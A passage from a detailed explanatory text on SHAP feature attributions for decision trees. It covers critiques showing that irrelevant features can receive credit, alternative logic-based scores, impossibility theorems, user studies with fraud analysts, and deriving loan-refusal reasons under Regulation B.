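| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total Shapley weight of 1/4, so the SHAP value of x4 is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each of the other features, so x4 has the largest attribution even though it is irrelevant. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, later revised for *Communications of the ACM*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) find the same pattern in a four-feature decision tree.

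If x4 were 0, the output would have to be 0. Because x4 is 1, the output could be 1, so x4 raises the expected output and its SHAP value is correctly positive. The model predicts 0 despite x4. Ranking the features by the absolute size of their SHAP values hides this because it ignores the sign, as it did for passenger ID in the Titanic example.

Huang and Marques-Silva warn that a positive score might suggest that x4 could help to change the prediction. They say it could not, because no smallest set of feature changes that alters the prediction includes x4. That is true, but only because x4 already has the value that an output of 1 requires.

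They also analyse a more natural example, a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease. The tree predicts the disease for a patient who is over five, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and the rural area together are a sufficient reason for the prediction, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value of −0.143 is over three times the size of the values for area and vomiting, which are 0.045 each. The value for age is 0.357. A doctor can still learn from the SHAP values that the absence of petechiae counts against the diagnosis, which is true of the tree but is not part of either sufficient reason.

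### How often does this happen?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and output 0 or 1. For each function, they computed the exact SHAP values and sufficient reasons for all 16 possible inputs.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
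| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature has zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how often the problems occur, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 cases is affected. The 1,048,576 cases contained 105,184 reversed rankings, so at most about 10% of cases have one. For relevant features with a score of zero, the limit is about 4%. Most of the functions are also arbitrary tables that a training algorithm would be unlikely to produce.

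Trained trees are better evidence, and Huang and Marques-Silva trained one on each of six public datasets with yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% of the cases for the best dataset and 59.4% for the worst. No relevant feature had a score of zero in any of the six datasets. In the meningitis tree, the ranking was reversed for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%), and Huang and Marques-Silva found a relevant feature with a score of zero for only two. The ranking was also reversed in 82 of 486 cases for a textbook tree that judges whether fruit is ripe.

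These counts treat every combination of feature values as equally likely. In the meningitis tree, the SHAP values for a patient with the disease add up to about 0.28, so the tree must predict the disease for 72% of the combinations, a share few clinics would see among their patients. Huang and Marques-Silva also tested decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin, on cases drawn from five datasets. Between 11.5% and 33.3% of those cases had reversed rankings, although they still computed the SHAP values as if every combination were equally likely. Reversals clearly occur outside invented examples too, but zeros for relevant features seem to be rare there.

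*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that SHAP scores can conflict with feature relevance in models with arbitrarily many features. One construction joins two functions with a new feature that switches between them. The second function outputs 1 whenever the first does, and sometimes when the first doesn't. Suppose both output 0 for some input and the switch selects the second. Flipping the switch to the first function never turns a 0 into a 1, so the switch is irrelevant to this prediction. It still gets a positive SHAP score, because knowing that it selects the second function raises the expected output.

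The proofs give only a loose lower bound on how often an irrelevant feature gets credit. For four features, the construction guarantees at least 249 functions where this happens, whereas the search found 65,320. Huang and Marques-Silva submitted this paper to NeurIPS in 2023, which rejected it, and they recommend reading the public reviews.

### Back to fever and cough

The trees that Lundberg and colleagues used to argue for SHAP values also contain the conflict, in its mildest form. With all four kinds of patient equally common, we get:

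| Patient | Output | Sufficient reasons | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, both symptoms | 80 | Fever with cough | 30 | 30 |
| Model A, fever only | 0 | No cough | 10 | −30 |
| Model A, cough only | 0 | No fever | −30 | 10 |
| Model A, neither | 0 | No fever; no cough | −10 | −10 |
| Model B, both symptoms | 90 | Fever with cough | 30 | 35 |
| Model B, fever only | 0 | No cough | 10 | −35 |
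| Model B, cough only | 10 | Cough with no fever | −30 | 15 |
| Model B, neither | 0 | No cough | −10 | −15 |

In four of the eight rows, an irrelevant symptom gets 10 points of credit, positive or negative. It never outranks a relevant symptom, and no relevant symptom gets zero. There is no conflict for the patient with both symptoms, whom Lundberg and colleagues chose for their comparison.

In Model A, SHAP gives fever 10 points for a patient who has a fever but no cough. Before we know about the cough, a fever makes the high score more likely, but once we know there is no cough, the fever adds nothing. SHAP averages over these two cases, while relevance depends only on what is needed to guarantee the output.

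The table also depends on treating outputs as equal only if they match exactly. With the unrounded leaf values, the absence of a cough might no longer guarantee exactly the same output, which would make the fever relevant too. For numerical outputs, the critics therefore treat outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, δ, which SHAP does not need. Raising δ can make a feature relevant without any change in the model. In Model B, the output without a fever can only be 0 or 10. If δ is 10, the absence of a fever is therefore a second sufficient reason for the output of a patient with neither symptom, and fever changes from irrelevant to relevant.

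### Smooth models

Létoffé and colleagues give two examples with real-valued features and outputs to address the suspicion that the conflicts come from the sudden jumps in a tree's output. In the first, x1 and x2 lie between −½ and 1½. The output equals x1 if x1 is at least ½. If x1 is lower, the output is x2 + 1 when x2 is at least ½ and x2 − 2 otherwise.

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. The mean output is ½. It rises to 1 if we know only x1 and to 1½ if we know only x2, so the SHAP values are again 0 for x1 and ½ for x2.

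This function still jumps at ½. The second example joins four pieces without a jump and is Lipschitz continuous, so there is a limit to how fast its output can change. It contains an adjustable constant, which Létoffé and colleagues set to ¼. The means are then ¾ with nothing known, 1 with x1 known and 1¼ with x2 known, so the SHAP values are 0 for x1 and ¼ for x2. They print the means from the first example, which are correct for a constant of ½, but the value for x1 is zero either way. They also cite work arguing that the conflict can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

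Continuity was never a likely cure. The zero comes from two averages that happen to cancel, and a smooth function has averages too.

### Does the conflict refute SHAP?

One reply is that SHAP values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is flawed. SHAP values measure average changes in the expected output, while relevance concerns what would guarantee or change the prediction.

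Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that there is no problem because the two measures cannot be compared. They insist that an irrelevant feature should have no importance and a relevant one should have some. They quote earlier researchers on Shapley explanations, who promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of zero. They also argue that relevance captures what matters because the features changed in adversarial examples, which alter as few features as possible to change a prediction, are always relevant.

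The argument based on earlier promises depends on what "influence" means. In the missingness axiom, a feature has influence if it changes the value function, as x2 does in the two-feature tree. The SHAP values therefore satisfy the axiom, as promised, but a reader who took "influence on the prediction" in its everyday sense could fairly feel misled.

The argument from adversarial examples is stronger because many people read attributions to decide what to change. Suppose the two-feature tree sets an interest rate, and an applicant's rate is 3%. The SHAP values attribute the result entirely to x2, but changing x2 leaves the rate at 3%, while changing x1 moves it. Anyone who uses SHAP values to choose what to change can be misled as Huang and Marques-Silva describe, and better software won't help because the calculation is already exact.

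If the applicant instead asks why the rate is above the 2.5% average, the sufficient reason, which is only that x1 fixes the rate, is a poor answer. The average is 3% among applicants with x1 = 1 and 3.5% among those with x2 = 1, and both facts are relevant to the question.

Unlike SHAP's averages, explanations that guarantee a prediction can also change greatly because of a single exception. Suppose a symptom leads to the same diagnosis in all but one of a million combinations of the other features. The symptom alone is then not a sufficient reason for the diagnosis, and every feature needed to rule out the exception becomes relevant, even if no patient could have that combination. SHAP would give those features values near zero, which is what most users would want.

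In a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote, other researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigor, and they want the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP to be reassessed. They are right about popularity, but a tree built to produce a conflict doesn't show that any of those studies drew a wrong conclusion. That would depend on whether the studies' authors read the scores as average effects or as guarantees.

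The flaws in SHAP values may still matter in practice, even though the software often estimates the values instead of computing them exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adds that an approximation to a misleading value can also mislead.

The critique therefore refutes a common reading of SHAP values, that a score of zero means the prediction doesn't depend on a feature and a high score means it does. It does not refute SHAP as a measure of average effects.

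### Changing the value function

The critics have not abandoned the Shapley value. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the formula and look for a better value function to put into it. The one they recommend in their 2026 overview is

f_x(S) = 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature tree, the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In the four-feature model, x1, x2 and x3 get 1/3 each and x4 gets 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, because the value function depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

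The correction loses a lot of information. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that the missing petechiae counted against a diagnosis. They add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the mean, so they can't show how much each feature contributed to a $300 increase in an insurance premium. For a patient with both symptoms, fever and cough each get ½ in both models, so the scores don't reflect the extra 10 points Model B gives for a cough. Lundberg and colleagues used that change to show that older methods were inconsistent.

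Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address part of this loss. They object that an all-or-nothing value function treats all insufficient sets alike, even if one of them comes much closer to guaranteeing the prediction. Their AxFi scores start from the smallest sets of features whose alteration can change the prediction. Each such set Y has a weight w, the number of altered cases in which the prediction changes. Knowing any feature in Y blocks that route, so the value function adds up the weights of the routes that S blocks and divides by the number of routes, n. The Shapley value then has a simple form:

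AxFi score of feature i = (1/n) · Σ w/|Y|, over the sets Y that contain i

The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y|−1), which makes no difference if no set has more than two features.

In one of their examples, a prediction can change if we alter features 1 and 2 (in one way), features 1 and 3 (in four ways) or features 2 and 3 (in two ways). AxFi gives feature 1 a score of (½ + 2)/3 = 5/6, feature 2 a score of (½ + 1)/3 = ½, and feature 3 a score of (2 + 1)/3 = 1. The all-or-nothing value function would give each feature 1/3, because fixing any two of them guarantees the prediction. Although AxFi distinguishes these features, it still gives fever and cough ½ each for the patient with both symptoms in Models A and B.

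### Rankings and running times

The critics use rank-biased overlap to measure how far the new scores' rankings depart from SHAP's in practice. Their settings give half the weight to first place. Two identical rankings score about 0.97, and swapping the top two features in one of them lowers the score to 0.47.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling, and report essentially no correlation between the results. For boosted trees, the average overlap between the two methods' top features was low, between 0.05 and 0.43 on three datasets. But the methods mostly agreed about the top features of single decision trees, the kind of model that one can check by hand. The average overlap was 0.84 and about 0.70 on the two datasets where they used such trees, while random rankings of so few features would average about 0.4 and 0.3.

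On complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases to see whether a set of values guarantees the prediction. If the sample is the training data and a patient has a unique blood pressure reading, that reading alone passes the check, because no other case shares it. Unique measurements cause the same problem for conditional SHAP values. In this experiment, nuSHAP replaced the training data with artificial cases that the SHAP software had generated, which share many of the patient's values.

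Huang and colleagues compared AxFi with SHAP and with an older logic-based score, WFFA, which counts the sufficient reasons that contain a feature and gives shorter ones more weight. The table shows average overlaps for the Shapley version of AxFi, with SHAP values ranked by size.

| Model and dataset | AxFi and SHAP | AxFi and WFFA | AxFi running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, Adult | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
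| Single tree, COMPAS | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| Single tree, Recidivism | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.009 |
| Single tree, Auto-MPG | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Single tree, Boston House Prices | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| Boosted trees, Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.969 |
| Boosted trees, Vehicle | 0.36 | 0.18 | 493 |
| Boosted trees, Wine | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.473 |

AxFi and WFFA both give zero to every irrelevant feature and a positive score to every relevant one, but on two of the three boosted models they agree with each other less than AxFi agrees with SHAP. Relevance divides the features into two groups but does not determine their ranking within each group. Anyone who replaces SHAP with a logic-based score still has to choose among several, and no small tree can show which one is right.

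For a single tree, AxFi takes polynomial time. SHAP took 1.5 to 26 seconds on the same trees, but only because Huang and colleagues had to use the slow Kernel SHAP, since Tree SHAP doesn't support the package that trained the trees. On the boosted models, SHAP took about a thousandth of a second. AxFi took over eight minutes on the Vehicle model, which has just 20 trees of depth three per class, and the number of sets it must list for boosted models can grow exponentially.

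## Does success on small trees validate explanations of large models?

Even if SHAP gives the right answers on small trees, it may not follow that we can rely on it for larger models. Most people use SHAP on models they cannot read, where they have no independent way to check the values. It seems reasonable to trust a method on these models if it gives the right answer wherever we can check, as we can on small trees. But the counterexamples of Huang and Marques-Silva call into question whether SHAP's answers on small trees are right.

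### What carries over to larger trees

A consistent method never gives a feature less credit when a model relies on it more. This must hold for every model, so two small trees, Models A and B, are enough to show that gain and Saabas values are inconsistent. Success on these trees is weaker evidence, because a method that passes on both could still fail on another tree.

But the case for SHAP includes proofs as well as tests. Young's theorem applies to any number of features, and local accuracy holds for trees of any depth. Each of the mortality model's 6,765 trees is at most four splits deep, so a person could check any one of them by hand. Path-dependent and interventional SHAP values add up across trees, so if they are correct for every small tree in a model, they are correct for the whole model.

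This argument is sound if "right" means equal to the Shapley value of a chosen value function. But the tree doesn't determine that standard. We can see Model A's output for every patient, but not Fever's share of the 60 points. We can call 30 the correct answer only if we already have a rule for dividing the two symptoms' joint effect. This differs from testing a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight, whose mass doesn't depend on the scale's reading.

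Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that an equal split can mean little, using a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The expected output stays at zero until every feature is known, so the last feature to be added gets the whole output. Averaged over all orders, each feature's SHAP value is 1/d of the output. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP values are as uninformative about such a model as an equal split would be about a linear one. Equal credit is defensible here, since setting either feature to zero would make the output zero, but we can't use the SHAP formula to refute someone who thinks the 10 matters more.

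### One symptom in two columns

In Models A and B, the symptoms are independent and each has one column in the data. Real datasets often have several columns that record nearly the same thing, and Kumar and colleagues show that this alone can change the explanation.

Suppose a clinic records every cough in two identical columns, which leaves Model A's predictions unchanged. For a patient with both symptoms, fever and cough get 30 points each when there is one cough column. With two, conditional SHAP gives fever 33.3 points and each cough column 13.3. Fever gains because it adds more once the cough is known, and it now comes after at least one cough column in two thirds of the feature orders instead of half. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether the auditors count a perfect stand-in for a sensitive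 feature as a separate feature.

The interventional version avoids this if the model ignores the second column, but a random forest would probably use both. If half the trees use one cough column and half use the other, Fever gets 30 points and each cough column gets 15. Cough ties with Fever on the small tree, but the two cough columns rank below Fever in the forest.

Retraining can also shift credit from one column to the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, which means that they carry much the same information. Suppose two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when we switch models. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features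 unranked and so is incomplete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to single features fail, even when the function is not complicated, although attribution to whole groups can still succeed.

A large model can also contain behavior that would be obvious in a small tree. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which the model discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic combinations that Kernel SHAP creates when it fills in unknown features, so the resulting explanations make the model look fair. In a tree with four leaves, anyone reading it would notice the extra branch that separates real cases from unrealistic ones.

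### Same SHAP value, opposite behaviour

The axioms constrain the attributions but don't determine what a reader may conclude from them. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature, x, which has a standard normal distribution. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and its mean output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of x is 2. That person might reasonably think that a higher x would raise the score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower the score.

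In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. Three small trees that predict risk from body temperature alone illustrate how it works. Suppose patients are split equally among five temperature bands, and we want to explain the score of a patient in the middle band.

| Temperature band | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
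|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle (our patient) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean output** | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **SHAP value of temperature** | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three models give this patient the same score and the same SHAP value. Yet a slightly higher temperature raises the score in the first model, lowers it in the second and makes no difference in the third. We can also change the SHAP value without changing a model's scores at temperatures near the patient's. If the first model output 40 in the lowest band instead of 0, its mean output would be 20 and the SHAP value would be 0.

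The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete (that is, locally accurate) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but do not prove it.

There are two further conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the patient's value, with some of the background data outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of two specified ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Suppose we then use the attribution to decide whether a model is rising or falling near the patient. Let specificity be the lowest chance, over all the rising models, that we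 correctly call the model rising, and let sensitivity be the corresponding chance for the falling ones. However we use the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the attribution, achieves exactly 1.

Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the theorem's condition on the class of models, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover decision trees because their outputs are flat steps. Still, the table shows that four splits are enough for the same construction. With only one split on one feature, the naive reading would be safe, since a positive SHAP value would mean the patient is on the side with the higher output.

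The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often people would be misled. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages, for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, if n = 2 and the feature has mean 0 and variance 0.75, then for a person with x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1 and the SHAP value is a/4 − 1. The slope is positive when a is above ½, but the SHAP value is positive only when a is above 4. Their signs disagree when a is between ½ and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

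They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test, while plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The experiments did not include tree ensembles, so the size of the problem for those models is uncertain.

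One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. This is especially practical for trees. A tree four levels deep has at most 15 splits, so the mortality model's 6,765 trees have at most 101,475 thresholds. Changing one feature at a time for one patient, and running the model once in each gap between that feature's neighbouring thresholds, would show exactly how the patient's predicted risk responds to each feature separately. This would take about 100,000 runs.

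### How much an attribution reveals about the model

On Model A, a reader can learn far more from SHAP values than on a large model. Suppose we know only that a model uses fever and cough, that the symptoms are independent and each affects half of all patients, and that scores are never negative. We then learn that a patient with both symptoms scores 80 and that the SHAP values are 30 and 30. Let n, f and c be the unknown scores for patients with neither symptom, only a fever and only a cough. The SHAP formula gives two equations:

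f = n + 3c and c = n + 3f

Adding them gives f + c = −n. Since no score is negative, all three must be zero, and we have recovered all of Model A from one explanation. With ten yes-or-no features, a prediction and its SHAP values would give us 11 numbers from which to determine 1,024 outputs.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this difference formally. They start with a class of functions to which the model is known to belong. From these they keep the ones that make the same prediction for the case in question, and then only those that also have the same explanation. An explanation is informative if this last step lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels:

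R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σ_i · f(x_i) ]

Here x_1 to x_n are random cases, and a coin toss sets each σ_i to +1 or −1. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. Ruling out some functions doesn't count if the rest can fit random labels just as well.

Interventional SHAP values are provably informative for trees of depth at most K if n is large enough. Because of local accuracy, SHAP values reveal the model's mean output. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. If fitting the random labels uses all of them, the tree has little freedom left to produce the required mean, and some labels become impossible to fit.

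If tree depth is unlimited, SHAP values are not informative. A deep tree can put each of the n cases in its own tiny leaf, fit any labels there, and use its predictions elsewhere to produce any SHAP values. The same holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum exactly.

Any tree that splits on only one feature can be written as a sum of single-split trees, so the second result also applies to boosted models built from single-split trees, as long as the number of trees is unlimited. Even if we can read every tree in an ensemble, we may therefore learn little about the ensemble from its SHAP values.

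This partly explains why SHAP values look so good on small trees, where they can leave out little about the model. It doesn't explain why SHAP passed tests that the Saabas method failed, because the proof for shallow trees relies on local accuracy, which Saabas values also satisfy. SHAP did better in the Mechanical Turk studies because it gave interchangeable symptoms equal credit.

The definition is also all-or-nothing, so any drop in complexity counts as informative, however small. The proof for shallow trees needs at least 2^K random cases to find a drop, which means four cases for Model A but over a billion for the tweet model's trees, which were up to 30 splits deep. SHAP values for a tree of unlimited depth count as uninformative, even though they still reveal its mean output exactly, which someone might want to know.

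Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable around the case. The theorems don't quite establish this, because an attribution may be enough to answer an auditor's narrow question. But it is sensible to ask developers to disclose such properties, because they know how deep their trees are, and readers can infer more or less from an explanation depending on what they already know about the model.

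### Do people make better decisions with SHAP values?

Even an attribution that reveals little about the whole model could help someone notice a bad prediction. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, point out that matching people's intuitions about a simple tree doesn't show that SHAP helps people do this, so they tested directly whether it does.

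In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a random forest was right when it predicted that a person earned more than $50,000. They judged each of ten people twice, first with the forest's confidence score and then with Tree SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further test ruled out a change of more than five percentage points.

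A second experiment, with 57 people and a model of school grades that used 13 features, found no significant benefit either. The SHAP values did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 with them. The participants knew some machine learning but were not experts in the subject matter. Such experts might make better use of the same information.

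Other studies have tested experts. Lundberg and colleagues found that anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen with a model and SHAP explanations than without either, but that experiment can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the predictions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) separated them, using three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 online purchases. The analysts became faster but less accurate when they saw the model's score, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. However, half of the purchases were fraudulent.

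In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other useless details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each condition.

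| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Data and model score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| Score and Tree SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Score and Saabas values | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

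The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding Tree SHAP values made them 16 seconds slower per decision and did not significantly change the revenue lost or the accuracy. Tree SHAP and Saabas values differ clearly on Models A and B, but produced no significant difference in any measure here. The analysts felt more confident with LIME and Saabas values, but their decisions were no better.

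With only three analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The times are also hard to compare, because the analysts saw Tree SHAP before the other explanations and may have learned to ignore explanations as they went on. Still, if consistency mattered much for this task, the experiment would probably have shown some sign of it.

People may trust attributions even without validation. Kumar and colleagues describe a company where managers judged a model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuitions. Their reasoning resembles that behind the small-tree tests, but they had no known tree to check their intuitions against.

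### Reasons for refusing a loan

In credit decisions, someone has to turn attributions into words. Under Regulation B, a US lending rule, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) examines how to derive such reasons from boosted trees.

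They calculate Shapley values for groups of related features. A card's balance, limit and utilization (the balance divided by the limit) belong in one group, because changing only one of them would create a record that no applicant could have. They warn that the Tree SHAP values of the separate features do not necessarily add up to the group's Shapley value, as we saw when we merged the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

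The error can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose a model adds 12 risk points if an applicant has a high balance, a low limit and a recent missed payment, and 1 more point for the missed payment whether or not the other two conditions hold. Compared with an applicant who has none of these, the SHAP values are 4 for the balance, 4 for the limit and 5 for the missed payment. Adding the balance and limit values together as "card use" makes card use the main reason, by 8 points to 5. If we instead combine balance and limit into one feature before calculating the SHAP values, card use gets 6 points and the missed payment gets 7, so the missed payment is the main reason.

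This problem cannot occur in a tree with only two levels of splits. Each leaf depends on at most two features, and the Shapley value splits their joint effect equally. If both features are in one group, the group gets both halves, and if they are in different groups, each group gets one half, so adding up the features' separate values always gives the correct value for each group. Models A and B and all the trees in the 2019 study have two levels, so they could not have revealed the problem. It arises only from interactions among at least three features, which trees of depth three or more can contain.

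Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the problem by calculating the group values directly. With six groups, the exact calculation takes only 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant.

The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. In one simulation, a refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available card credit. The delinquency contributed most to the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed. When the sample was limited to those with payment histories more like the applicant's, card use contributed most, because they used only 27% of their credit on average. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons, and each time the contributions added up exactly to the average difference in scores. Under Regulation B's official interpretations, more than one comparison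 is acceptable, including with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

Neither answer guarantees that paying down the card would get the loan approved. In the simulated model, somewhat higher card use even lowers the predicted risk for some applicants with short credit histories. An applicant who wants to know what to change would learn more if the lender lowered the balance, recalculated the utilization, reran the model, and reported whether the new score would pass.
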